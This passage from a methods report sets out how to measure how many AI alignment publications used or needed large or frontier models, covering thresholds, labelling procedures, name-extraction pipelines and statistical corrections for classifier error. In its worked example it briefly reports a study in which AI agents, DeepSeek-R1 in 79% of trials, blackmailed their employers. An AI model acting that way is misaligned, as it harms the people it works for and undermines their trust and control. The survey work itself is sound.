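A fixed compute threshold works badly for identifying frontier models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) considers thresholds including 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 but was trained with about a thirtieth of that compute, so the frontier share for that year would be zero no matter which models researchers used. In later years, models would still count as frontier under the same threshold long after they had fallen behind.

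*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* instead measures how far a model's training compute is from that of the largest model trained so far. The paper suggests this as a way to decide which developers should face extra reporting requirements, and it considers bands of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 orders of magnitude. If the largest model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, these bands would start at about 3.2 × 10²⁵, 10²⁵ and 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

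The compute band solves the problem of dates, but compute is an imperfect guide to ability, and outsiders can often only estimate it for closed models. Distance on a general measure of ability, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, fits the definition of a frontier model better. Where no ability score exists, the compute band can be used instead.

A fixed threshold of 1 billion parameters is reasonable for "large", as long as whoever compiles the data also repeats the count at 100 million and 7 billion. The threshold for "frontier" needs to depend on the date of the experiments. The compilers should record each model's name and size, not just whether it met the threshold, so that others can apply different thresholds later.

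### A decision procedure

1. Check that the publication meets the rule for inclusion in the corpus.
2. List every model the researchers ran or trained. Ignore models they only mention.
3. Write the central claim in one sentence.
4. Give each model one or more roles. If the central claim is about how well a model does research, that model is an object of study. Record all other assistance in a separate column and ignore it in the remaining steps.
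5. Count the publication towards the use share if any remaining model learned from broad data and has at least 1 billion parameters. If a company has not published a general-purpose model's size, assume that it qualifies unless there is evidence that it is smaller.
6. Count it towards the frontier use share if any of these models was among the most capable when the experiments took place.
7. Ask whether people or smaller systems could have established the central claim, and then whether a weaker large model could have. Answer "unclear" unless the wording of the claim or experimental evidence settles it, and report the unclear cases separately.

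The table below applies this procedure to the two automated-researcher studies and four examples from *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI*, the forum study of 521 contributions. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) consists mainly of definitions and proofs. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tests one defence on three models of different kinds. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) examines whether AI agents will act against their employers, for example through blackmail. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) trains OpenAI's o1 to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

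The forum study classified *Deliberative Alignment* as needing a frontier model, partly because the paper did not establish the result with a weaker one. The procedure leaves open whether a weaker model would have been enough, since the lack of a successful test on one does not show that such a test would fail.

| Publication | Main models and roles | Used a large model | Used a frontier model | Needed a large model | Needed a frontier model |
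|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* | None | Outside the corpus | Outside the corpus | Outside the corpus | Outside the corpus |
| *Latent Adversarial Training* | ResNet-50, DeBERTa-v3-large and Llama-2-7B-chat as objects of study | Yes, Llama | No | No, the defence also worked on the two smaller models | No |
| *Agentic Misalignment* | o3, Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 and others as objects of study | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, weaker models also blackmailed |
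| *Deliberative Alignment* | o1 as object of study, modified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Wen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 and two Qwen models as objects of study; Claude also as instrument | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Chen and colleagues | Claude agents and the models they trained as objects of study; LLM judges as instruments | Yes | Probably, Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Unclear |

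## Identifying the models a publication used

The decision procedure requires a list of every model the researchers ran or trained. People can compile that list by reading if the sample contains a few hundred publications. For larger samples, software has to do most of the compiling, and two studies of science as a whole offer tested methods.

Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, listed 1,629 foundation models (their term for costly, reusable pretrained models) and looked up the papers that cited them. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the text of 21 million papers for the names of language models. Both then used classifiers to separate researchers who ran a model from those who only mentioned it. Their totals aren't comparable because the first list includes image classifiers and biology models, while Dunivin counted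 only generative language models.

### Getting the full text

Abstracts are the easiest text to collect, but they leave out too much detail about which models a paper used. For *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read the abstracts of 61,077 biomedical papers about AI. It found that 8,506 (13.9%) used a named LLM. Many of the others probably used no LLM, so this doesn't show how many LLM-using papers the search missed. But only 5,242 of the 8,506 remained after the researchers removed older model types such as BERT, tools that were not models, and names as general as "ChatGPT" or "Claude". They acknowledge that the main text may have given a more specific name. An alignment abstract that promises results on "several leading LLMs" wouldn't identify any of them, and abstracts will seldom mention a model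 that only graded answers.

Full-text data can seem to be missing because of a software fault. When Trišović and colleagues first requested papers from Semantic Scholar, a free academic search engine, 62% of the open-access ones seemed to lack the reference data they needed. They built their own system for reading PDFs, then discovered that the gap came from a bug that affected large requests. In the end, 80% of their papers came only from Semantic Scholar's ready-made text, 5% only from the PDFs, and 15% from both. If they had relied on the first download, they would have mistaken missing data for an absence of models. A publication whose text is missing should therefore be recorded as missing data, not as one that used no model.

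### Finding the names

The citation method starts with the paper that introduced each model. Trišović and colleagues found 522,248 papers that cited at least one of these papers, with 1.43 million citations in the text, and extracted three sentences of context for each citation. Because a citation points to one particular paper, the method is unlikely to confuse a model with something else. The researchers checked 50 citation sentences from each of their two text sources and found no false detections.

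The method misses any model that a paper uses but never cites, or cites only once, as background in the introduction. Some models also have no paper to cite. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 171 language-model architectures in a popular software library from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and found that the documentation for 80 of them linked to no arXiv paper. Some of the 80 may have a paper elsewhere, but a search that relied on those links would miss nearly half the architectures. The list of 1,629 models stops at the end of 2024, so it would need updating before being used on recent alignment work.

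Dunivin's method searches a paper's text for model names, so it can identify a model the paper doesn't cite. An AI agent drafted a dictionary of names, and Dunivin checked it and added missing ones found by searching language-processing papers. The dictionary has 159 basic names, grouped into 98 families such as GPT, Llama and Qwen. The software finds a basic name and then reads any version number, size or label attached to it, so it can assign "Mistral-48B-Instruct-v2" to the Mistral family even if that exact model isn't listed. It can't recognise a family that isn't in the dictionary, and it may miss unusual abbreviations or names garbled in the conversion from PDF.

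### Ruling out false matches

Many model names are also ordinary words. SOLAR is a language model, but "solar" in most papers refers to the sun, and Gemini, Falcon, Llama and OPT have other meanings too. Dunivin therefore searched for some names only with a version number or with words such as "prompting" nearby. For the model families most prone to confusion, Dunivin then used a classifier to check from the surrounding passage whether the name referred to the model.

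Training such a classifier takes more examples than one person can comfortably label. Dunivin labelled 150 passages by hand, checked that the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash gave similar answers, and had it label 1,500 more. Dunivin then used those labels to train SciBERT, a language model for scientific text that is small enough to run on millions of passages. Dunivin trained a second classifier the same way to judge whether the researchers had used the model, and used a third to find AI-disclosure statements, in which authors say how AI helped them write or prepare a paper.

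| Question | DeepSeek against human labels (F1) | SciBERT accuracy | SciBERT F1 | Papers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain a model name? | – | – | – | 339,787 |
| Does the name refer to the model? | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 220,844 |
| Did the paper's own authors use it? | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 178,531 |
| Is it more than a disclosure statement? | Not applicable; section headings supplied the labels | 0.98 | 0.96 | 167,451 |

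F1 combines the fraction of flagged cases that are correct with the fraction of true cases that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Of the 167,451 remaining papers, 157,446 date from January 2023 to June 2026, the period Dunivin analysed. The years 2019 to 2022 would need a separate run.

The SciBERT scores are less reassuring than they look because they measure agreement with DeepSeek's labels or with section headings, not with a person's judgment. For the question of author use, DeepSeek had also labelled 1,110 of the 1,500 passages as use, so a program that always answered "use" would have been right 74% of the time, with an F1 of 0.85. SciBERT's F1 was 0.93, which is only 0.08 higher.

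### Separating use from mention

Trišović and colleagues found that counting every paper that cites a foundation model as using one would have put adoption over five years at 2.6 times the true figure.

They had GPT-4.1-mini classify each three-sentence passage as background, use without changing the model's weights, or customisation (further training). They had also tried giving models the full paper, but the short passages worked best. To measure errors, they labelled 100 sentences in each category by hand. The classifier mistook 2.8% of background sentences for use and 1.8% for customisation.

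Those rates are low for individual sentences, but false positives can add up over a paper because one positive sentence is enough to count it as having used a model. If a paper mentions models in ten sentences, all of them background, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is misclassified as use is 1 − (1 − 0.046)¹⁰, or about 38%. Trišović and colleagues adjust their totals for this. Dunivin's pipeline also accepts a paper based on a single passage.

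A passage about somebody else's experiment is hard to classify. "GPT-4 refused 80% of the requests" could be the authors' own result or a summary of an earlier paper. Dunivin first asked DeepSeek to distinguish use by the authors, use by other researchers, and mere mention, but it did poorly on use by other researchers, with an F1 of 0.47. DeepSeek mostly confused that category with mere mention, so Dunivin merged the two. The merged category is adequate for an alignment count, since neither kind of passage belongs in the use share.

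Dunivin added the disclosure classifier late, after noticing how many authors report using ChatGPT to polish their prose. In a sample of 150 disclosure passages, 71% described help with the manuscript, 21% described other help with the work, and only 9% described a model that was an object of study or an instrument. (A passage could fall into more than one group.) To avoid discarding real uses, the software removed a passage only if the classifier was at least 95% confident. In testing, that setting wrongly removed 3 of 4,757 clear research uses. The classifier cannot catch assistance that authors describe outside disclosure passages, such as in a methods section, so some assistants, in the previous section's sense, will remain.

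Neither pipeline distinguishes a model that researchers studied from one that graded answers. Both are "use", and someone still has to assign the roles.

### What "GPT-4" leaves open

A *snapshot* is a fixed version of a hosted model, usually with a date in its name, such as gpt-4-0613. Few researchers report which snapshot they used. Korn, Metzger and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering*, read 286 papers from three leading conferences. They found a model name in 92% of the papers, a parameter count as part of the name in 39%, and an exact version in 16%.

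*Chasing Shadows* found a similar problem in work closer to alignment. More than half of its 72 papers concern the security or safety of LLMs themselves, and the rest apply LLMs to security tasks such as finding software flaws. The papers come from eight security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. An LLM had to be integral to each paper's contribution, so the sample can't be used to estimate what share of research uses LLMs, but it does show how well researchers identify their models.

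Two of fifteen reviewers read each paper independently, then discussed their differences. They found model ambiguity, meaning too little detail to identify the exact model, throughout 53 papers (73.6%) and for some of the models in another nine (12.5%). None of these papers discussed the problem. The standard was strict, as a paper could fall short by omitting a single detail, such as the *quantisation level*, the numerical precision to which a model's weights are rounded to save memory. Reviewers agreed well on this question, with a kappa of 0.69, compared with an average of 0.55 over the nine problems they looked for. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree.

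Other reviews report different rates because they differ in what they counted or which papers they sampled. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025) found versioning problems in 32.2% of 640 papers, but that category also covers unspecified software packages and datasets. *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found that researchers usually reported model versions, but it sampled only papers that explicitly used an LLM for a research task.

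Results can depend on which version of a model a study used. *Chasing Shadows* repeated a 2024 study of hate-speech detection that had named its model only as "GPT-4". With gpt-4-0613, the method was 88.7% accurate and found 82% of the hateful posts. With gpt-4-0125-preview, it was 77.2% accurate and found 41%. A third version, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, fell in between, but the original study could not have used it because it dates from April 2025. Comparing a publication's date with model release dates can often narrow down which version it used.

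How much a vague name matters depends on what is being counted:

- **By family**, "GPT-4" is enough.
- **By version**, it is not. A compiler has to leave the paper out, guess, or record it as unresolved. Wolfrath and colleagues dropped names with no version at all, which would bias a count if authors who write "ChatGPT" tend to use different models from authors who give a version number.
- **By size**, the answer varies with the family. Every plausible reading of "GPT-4" is far above 1 billion parameters, but "Qwen" could mean a model of 0.5 billion or 72 billion.
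- **By frontier status**, "GPT-4" in a paper from late 2024 might mean the 2023 original or the newer GPT-4o.

Trişović and colleagues had a small language model pick the version from the context or answer "unclear". They then divided the unclear cases among the versions in the same proportions as the clear ones. If six papers used a 7-billion-parameter Llama, two used a 70-billion-parameter one, and the size was unclear in two more, those two would add 1.5 to the smaller model's count and 0.5 to the larger model's. This is reasonable for estimating a total if papers that omit the size resemble those that give it, but it can't establish which version any one paper used.

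The labeller should look beyond the main text before recording a version as unresolved. Baltes and colleagues advise reviewers to check appendices and supplementary material, where authors sometimes put these details.

Labellers also need to record only the models the researchers ran, even if the paper draws conclusions about others. *Chasing Shadows* found unsupported generalisation from the tested models to others in 34 papers (47.2%), though in 19 of these it affected only part of the work. The 47.2% is rough, because the reviewers agreed less on this problem than on any other (kappa 0.27). In a typical case, researchers would test an attack on a small Llama model and present it as a threat to GPT models, and labellers should then list only the Llama model.

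### Adding size, access and dates

Once a model's name and version are known, its other properties can come from a reference table. Trišović and colleagues started with data from Epoch AI, and MIT students filled in many of the gaps. The researchers defined size as the total number of trainable parameters and classified each model as open, restricted to an API, unreleased, or undocumented.

Only the developer of a closed model knows how many parameters it has, and publishing the number would reveal something about the model's design and running costs to competitors. OpenAI has never published a figure for GPT-4. Trišović and colleagues list GPT-4 as an example of a model with more than 100 billion parameters, presumably based on an estimate. A dataset should keep published sizes and estimates in separate columns, with blanks where neither exists. Treating a blank as zero would put some of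 the largest models in the smallest category.

A model family can include both open and closed releases. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 and gpt-oss but not those of GPT-4, so "GPT" alone doesn't show whether a model is open. Dunivin marked such families as mixed unless the text identified a particular release. How the researchers accessed the model needs a separate column, since many people use open-weight models through a paid API and company staff can have internal access to closed models.

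A paper's publication date doesn't reliably show when its experiments took place. Wolfrath and colleagues found 172 papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5, and a third of them came out after Anthropic had withdrawn the model in October 2025. Outside researchers must have run their experiments between the release of the newest model they used and the first public version of the paper. If a model was at the frontier for only part of that interval, it may not have been at the frontier when the experiments took place.

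### Papers that use many models

Papers now commonly use several models. In Dunivin's data, 59.9% of papers used more than one model family, and those papers averaged about 3.5 families. The share using a single family fell from 55.1% in 2023 to 35.7% in the first half of 2026.

Because a paper can use several models, counting papers and counting uses can give different results. Suppose nine papers each run one closed model, and a tenth compares a closed model with nine open-weight ones. Only 10% of the papers used an open-weight model, but open-weight models account for 9 of the 19 uses, or 47%. Wolfrath and colleagues counted uses, which suited their question about how soon models disappear. For the use share, each paper must count once, however many models it tests.

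The data should have one row for each model in each paper, with the model's role, version, size, access type and release date. A paper counts towards a share if at least one of its rows qualifies. Merging a paper's rows too early loses information, such as which model had which role.

### One alignment paper, step by step

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the study of blackmail by AI agents, shows most of these problems at once.

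Anthropic released the study as a report, so a corpus built only from conference proceedings could miss it. The annual reviews of safety research include it.

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* names seven of the 16 models in the study, and the labeller would take the other nine from Anthropic's report. One of the seven, o3, is written almost the same way as the chemical formula for ozone, so anyone searching for it across all of science would have to check the context, though confusion is unlikely in a paper about AI agents.

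DeepSeek-R1 counts as used because the researchers themselves found that it resorted to blackmail in 79% of trials in the main scenario. The other six models count as used for the same reason, though the labeller should note that the researchers tested o3 in adapted scenarios after it misunderstood the original ones. All seven are objects of study. The labeller should also search the methods for any model that wrote scenarios or graded transcripts.

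The name "GPT-4o" can refer to more than one version of the model. *Chasing Shadows* tested three snapshots from 2024 alone. Unless an appendix specifies the version, it stays unresolved, but this doesn't affect whether the model meets the size threshold or its access type.

**Size, access and date.** For the seven named models, the reference table supplies the rest:

| Model | Access | Published parameters | Release |
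|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | Closed | None | March 2024 |
| GPT-4o | Closed | None | May 2024 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Closed | None | November 2024 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open-weight | 671 billion | January 2025 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Open-weight | 400 billion, of which 17 billion are active at a time | April 2025 |
| o3 | Closed | None | April 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | None | May 2025 |

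Sizes are missing for five of the seven models, but the two open-weight models are enough to put the paper above every threshold considered so far. Llama 4 Maverick uses only some of its parameters for each word it processes, so a compiler must decide whether to record the total or the active number. Trišović and colleagues' definition uses the total, which is 400 billion. The newest model, Claude Opus 4, was released in May 2025, which suggests that the experiments finished no earlier than that month, but Anthropic's staff could have used the model before its release.

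The complete entry has 16 rows, including the seven above, but the paper counts only once towards the use share. It also counts once towards the frontier use share, because o3 and Claude Opus 4 were among the most capable models at the time. Dunivin's family-level count would merge all the Claude models into one entry, which would be enough to establish that the researchers used an LLM, but not that they used a frontier model.

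## Turning labels into a percentage

The simplest estimate of the use share is the number of publications labelled as using large pretrained models divided by the total number in the corpus. This works if people have read every publication carefully. In a large corpus, software assigns most of the labels, and its false positives and false negatives rarely cancel out, so the compiler has to measure both on a smaller hand-labelled set and adjust the percentage.

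### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The adjustment needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of true users that the classifier marks as users, and *specificity* is the fraction of non-users that it leaves unmarked. If *T* is the true share, the marked publications consist of the users that the classifier found, *T* × sensitivity, and the non-users that it marked by mistake, (1 − *T*) × (1 − specificity). Together they make up the observed share:

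observed share = *T* × sensitivity + (1 − *T*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *T* gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers, which is statistically the same task as labelling publications.

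In an invented corpus of 2,000 publications, a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 marks 1,700 (85%) as using a large pretrained model. The corrected share is (0.85 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.75 / 0.85, or about 88%. The observed share is too low because publications that use these models are so common that the classifier misses more of them (about 88) than it wrongly marks among the rest (about 24). The same classifier would overestimate the share if the true share were below two-thirds.

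For a rare category, such as publications that needed a frontier model, the correction can be much larger. If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97 marks 5% of the corpus, the corrected share is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. About 59 of every 100 publications it marks are mistakes, because the 3% false positive rate applies to the roughly 98% of publications that don't belong to the category.

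The corrected figure for a rare category is also very sensitive to small errors in the specificity:

| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Observed share | 85% | 5% |
| Corrected share | 88.2% | 2.2% |
| Corrected share if specificity is really 1 point lower | 88.1% | 1.1% |
| Corrected share if specificity is really 2 points lower | 88.0% | 0% |
| Corrected share if sensitivity is really 1 point lower | 89.3% | 2.2% |

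If the observed share is below the false-positive rate, the formula gives a negative number. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) lists this among the main limitations. Researchers usually report zero in that case, but it is better to say that the classifier can't measure a share that small.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), a study of pregnancy and fetal harm in police crash reports, partly avoids this problem. Only about one in a thousand reports was a true case, so the study applied the correction only to reports picked out by an earlier search, 78% of which were true cases. An alignment count could similarly start by selecting publications that used a frontier model, since any publication that needed one must have used one. If 600 of the 2,000 publications used a frontier model, a 3% false-positive rate would produce about 17 mistakes among them, compared with 59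 in the whole corpus. However, the correction can't recover cases that the earlier search missed.

### How uncertain the corrected share is

The corrected share is uncertain because the hand-labelled set gives only estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues give this approximate variance:

variance = [ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *T*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *T*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ ] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

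*p* is the observed share among *n* machine-labelled publications, and *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity. *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of publications in the hand-labelled set that do and do not use large pretrained models, respectively. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

With 150 hand-labelled publications of each kind, the estimate for the common category is 88.2%, give or take 4.1 percentage points. The estimate for the rare category is 2.2%, give or take 3.1 points, so the data are compatible with zero. Labelling more publications by machine would barely improve the precision of this second estimate, because almost 90% of its variance comes from uncertainty about the specificity.

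Choosing carefully what people label can therefore reduce the margin. Lee and colleagues show that, for an accurate classifier, the margin is smallest when *m*₀/*m*₁ is about (1/*p* − 1) × √[(1 − *Sp*)/(1 − *Se*)]. For the common category, this is roughly one non-user for every four users. For the rare category, it is almost 15 non-cases for each case, which would reduce the margin from 3.1 to about 2.4 points with the same 300 labels.

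Estimating the share from hand labels alone is sometimes better than using a classifier and correcting its errors. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate beats the hand-label estimate for the same number of hand labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and both below about 0.85, it never does. If both are 0.95, it does only when the true share is between about 6% and 94%. A need share of 2% or 3% falls outside that range, so a team with time to read 500 publications would probably do better to pick them at random and report the share it finds.

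### When the error rates change over time

A classifier may work better on recent publications than on old ones, perhaps because it recognises "Claude" more reliably than the name of an obscure model from 2019. If the compiler corrects every year with the same error rates, the change in accuracy can look like a change in the share. For example, suppose the true share is 80% in both 2020 and 2025, specificity is 0.95 in both years, and sensitivity rises from 0.80 to 0.95. The classifier would mark 65% of publications as positive in 2020 and 77% in 2025. Correcting both with the 2025 error rates gives 67% and 80%, a false rise of 13 points.

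*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a worse example from real data. Two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions, and a third, Mistral Large, graded them. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind (95% interval: 19 to 49), because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but widened the interval, which then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

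Fiedler recommends checking Youden's *J* (sensitivity + specificity − 1) for each group before comparing groups. *J* is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that does no better than chance. Because the correction divides by *J*, a low value magnifies every error. In the biology example, *J* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Anyone compiling an alignment count should estimate *J* separately for at least 2019–2022, 2023 and 2024–2026, and shouldn't claim a trend if differences in *J* could explain it.

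### From sentences to publications

Researchers must measure error rates on the same unit as the share they want to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated judges for AI agents that handle transactions, measured sensitivity on patterns of failure but the observed rate on individual conversation turns. It therefore treated its corrected figure only as a guide to the order of magnitude.

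Alignment counts face this problem when a classifier reads sentences but the share concerns publications. With the 4.6% false-positive rate per sentence that Trišović and colleagues measured, the chance of wrongly marking a paper rises with its number of background citations, if the errors are independent:

| Background citations | Chance of a wrong mark |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 3 | 13% |
| 10 | 38% |
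| 20 | 61% |

The errors probably aren't independent, since an author who writes one confusing sentence about a model may well write several. The more the errors cluster, the fewer papers they affect, and in the extreme case they would affect only 4.6% of papers with ten citations. Checking whole papers by hand is therefore safer than calculating the rate from sentences.

Trišović and colleagues combined both approaches in a correction based on Bayes' theorem. They wanted to know how many papers with a given number of citing sentences were *false adopters*, meaning papers that the classifier marked although no sentence really described use. They worked this out in four steps:

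1. They counted the papers in which the classifier had marked exactly one sentence.
2. They hand-labelled samples of these to see how often the mark was wrong.
3. They used the 4.6% rate to calculate what fraction of all false adopters would have exactly one marked sentence. For papers with ten citing sentences, this is about 80%.
4. They divided the fraction of papers that were false adopters with one marked sentence by the fraction from step 3, which brings in the false adopters with two or more.

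As a made-up example, if 10% of ten-sentence papers have exactly one marked sentence and 30% of those marks are wrong, then 3% of all ten-sentence papers are false adopters with one mark. Dividing by 0.80 gives about 3.75% for false adopters with any number of marks. The researchers repeated the calculation for papers of other lengths, weighted the results by how common each length was, and subtracted the total from their count of adopters.

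Checking papers with only one marked sentence takes less work, because one judgement is enough to decide whether the paper is a false adopter. But the samples were small, with 20 sentences for each type of mark at each of five paper lengths. If 6 of 20 marks are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 12% to 54%.

Without the correction, the language model's labels would have overstated adoption by 22% and customisation by 124% over five years. Counting citations would have overstated adoption by 160%. These errors are relative, so a true customisation rate of 5% would appear as 11.2%. The error is larger for customisation because it is rarer. In 2024, for every paper that customised a model, about twelve cited or used one without customising it, and any of those could be wrongly labelled as customising.

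Trišović and colleagues didn't correct for adopters that the classifier missed. That was reasonable across all of science, where only 1.5% of publications adopted a model in 2024. A real adopter also had 2.9 adopting sentences on average, and the classifier would miss the paper only if it missed all of them. If it missed each of three sentences 20% of the time, independently, it would miss the paper less than 1% of the time.

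Alignment research is different because most of its publications probably used a large pretrained model. In the invented corpus of 2,000 publications, removing only the false positives would lower the share from 85% to about 84%, further from the true 88%. The 160% figure can't apply here either, because if 85% of alignment publications used a large pretrained model, even a method that marked every publication as using one would overstate the share by only 18%.

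### Drawing and labelling the sample

A random sample from the whole conference tracker would contain very little work from before 2023. A *stratified sample* avoids this by dividing the corpus into groups, or strata, and sampling from each. Combining eight years with 17 subfields would give 136 strata, many of them empty or nearly empty, so a coarser division is better:

- **2019–2023:** read all 215 papers.
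- **2024–2026:** read 150 papers from each year, spread over five subfield groups in proportion to their size. The groups could be interpretability, alignment training, attacks and defences, scalable oversight, and everything else.

That makes 665 papers, which a small team could read. If the team also wants a reliable figure for a small subfield, it can sample that subfield more heavily and give each paper from it less weight in the overall estimate.

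The same papers can serve as the validation set for a classifier, with two precautions. Anyone who adjusts the classifier's instructions should test them on other papers, because a classifier tuned on the validation set will look more accurate than it is. And if the team picks papers by the classifier's labels, it has to weight them before estimating the error rates. Suppose the team checks 100 of the 1,700 marked papers in the invented corpus and finds that 99 use large pretrained models, then checks 100 of the 300 unmarked papers and finds that 29 do. The unweighted sensitivity is 99/128, or 77%. But each marked paper in the sample represents 17 papers and each unmarked one represents 3, so the correct figure is (99 × 17) / (99 × 17 + 29 × 3), or 95%. The weighted labels also give the use share directly, as 1,770 / 2,000 = 88.5%, without the correction formula.

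Two coders should label every paper in the validation set independently, without seeing the classifier's label. The team should calculate their agreement before they discuss the disagreements, and a third person can settle any that remain. The standard statistic is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If both coders label 85% of papers as users, they would agree by chance on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of them. Observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of 0.61. If each coder labels only half of the papers as users, the same agreement gives a kappa of 0.80. Kappa can be low for a very common or very rare label even when coders seldom disagree, so the team should report the raw agreement as well.

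The use share and the need share require separate kappas, because need is harder to judge. In the forum study, the author's labels matched the classifier's on only 5 of 10 contributions. Even high agreement doesn't prove the labels are right, since two coders can misread the same instruction in the same way.

### Weighting the strata

To estimate the share for the whole corpus, the team multiplies each stratum's share by that stratum's fraction of the corpus and adds the results:

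weighted share = Σ *W*ₕ × *p*ₕ, where *W*ₕ = *N*ₕ / *N*

*N*ₕ is the number of publications in stratum *h*, *N* is the total, and *p*ₕ is the share in the sample from that stratum. If *n*ₕ is the size of that sample, the variance is

variance = Σ *W*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / (*n*ₕ − 1)

The factor (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) is zero for a stratum that the team reads in full, because nothing is left to chance there.

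The following shares are invented, while the numbers of papers are the tracker's:

| Years | Safety papers | Invented use share | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 114 | 30% | 34 |
| 2023 | 101 | 70% | 71 |
| 2024–2026 | 2,113 | 90% | 1,902 |
| All | 2,328 | 86% | 2,007 |

The pooled share is 86%. With the 665-paper sample, its margin of error would be about 2.4 points. The plain average of the eight yearly shares is (4 × 30% + 70% + 3 × 90%) / 8 = 57.5%.

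Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things. The pooled share is the chance that a randomly chosen paper used a large pretrained model. The plain average describes a typical year, so each of the 9 papers from 2019 counts as much as 111 papers from 2026. Relabelling one 2019 paper would move the plain average by 1.4 percentage points and the pooled share by 0.04. The pooled share is suited to estimating how much published research relied on these models, but the yearly shares should appear next to it.

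### Combining a few human labels with many machine labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses the machine labels for the whole corpus and the human labels to correct their average error. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the estimate of a share as

estimate = machine share in the whole corpus + (human share − machine share) in the hand-labelled sample

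Suppose people label a random 300 of the 2,000 invented publications and find that 258 (86%) used large pretrained models. The classifier marks only 249 of the same 300 (83%), because it misses 13 that used them and wrongly marks 4 that didn't. Its estimate for the sample is therefore 3 percentage points too low. Adding 3 points to its 85% estimate for the whole corpus gives 88%.

The 95% margin of error is

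1.96 × √(variance of the errors / *n* + variance of the machine labels / *N*)

where *n* is the number of hand-labelled publications and *N* the number labelled by machine. An error is the machine label minus the human label, so it is 1, 0 or −1. In the example, the margin is 3.1 points. Hand labels alone would have given 86%, with a margin of 3.9 points, and it would take about 480 of them to bring that down to 3.1. The machine labels helped because the classifier's mistakes vary much less from one publication to the next than the true labels do.

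The method gives valid intervals no matter how poor the classifier is, as long as it wasn't trained or tuned on the hand-labelled sample. But a poor classifier can make the interval wider than it would be with hand labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies both machine shares by a number, λ. Setting λ to 0 ignores the classifier, and setting it to 1 gives the formula above. With a well-chosen λ, the estimate is at least as precise as one from hand labels alone.

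*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning how many labels a team needs. In a very large corpus with the same pattern of errors as the example, a margin of 2 points would require about 540 hand labels, compared with about 1,160 without the classifier. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) uses the model to guide which items people label, while keeping the intervals valid.

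Prediction-powered inference can go wrong if the hand-labelled sample comes from a different population. A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 would mark 86.5% of publications in a recent period when the true share was 90%, 3.5 points too low, and 35.5% in an early period when the true share was 30%, 5.5 points too high. Correcting the early estimate with the recent sample would therefore move it from 35.5% to 39%, further from the truth. The sensitivity and specificity correction would give 30%, because it does not depend on the true share in the hand-labelled sample.

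Lee and colleagues prefer the sensitivity and specificity correction for this reason, whereas Fiedler found the tuned version of prediction-powered inference more reliable when each group had its own hand labels. Their results are compatible. A team should use prediction-powered inference if it hand-labels a random sample from every period. If it has to reuse labels from another period, it should use the sensitivity and specificity correction and explain why the error rates are likely to be the same in both periods.

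Applying the method separately within each stratum and then weighting the results can also give narrower intervals. In simulations with two strata, *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) found large gains in precision when the classifier's errors differed between the strata and little change otherwise. Alignment papers from 2020 and 2026 probably differ enough for this to help.

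These formulas assume that rows are independent, which fails if the data have several rows per publication, such as one for each model or sentence. A *cluster bootstrap* handles this by repeatedly drawing whole publications at random, with replacement, and recalculating the share each time. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compared reviews of 82 scientific papers, resampled the papers 10,000 times. It also varied the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each round, so the interval covered uncertainty from both sampling and the classifier's accuracy.

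### Missing texts and unclear labels

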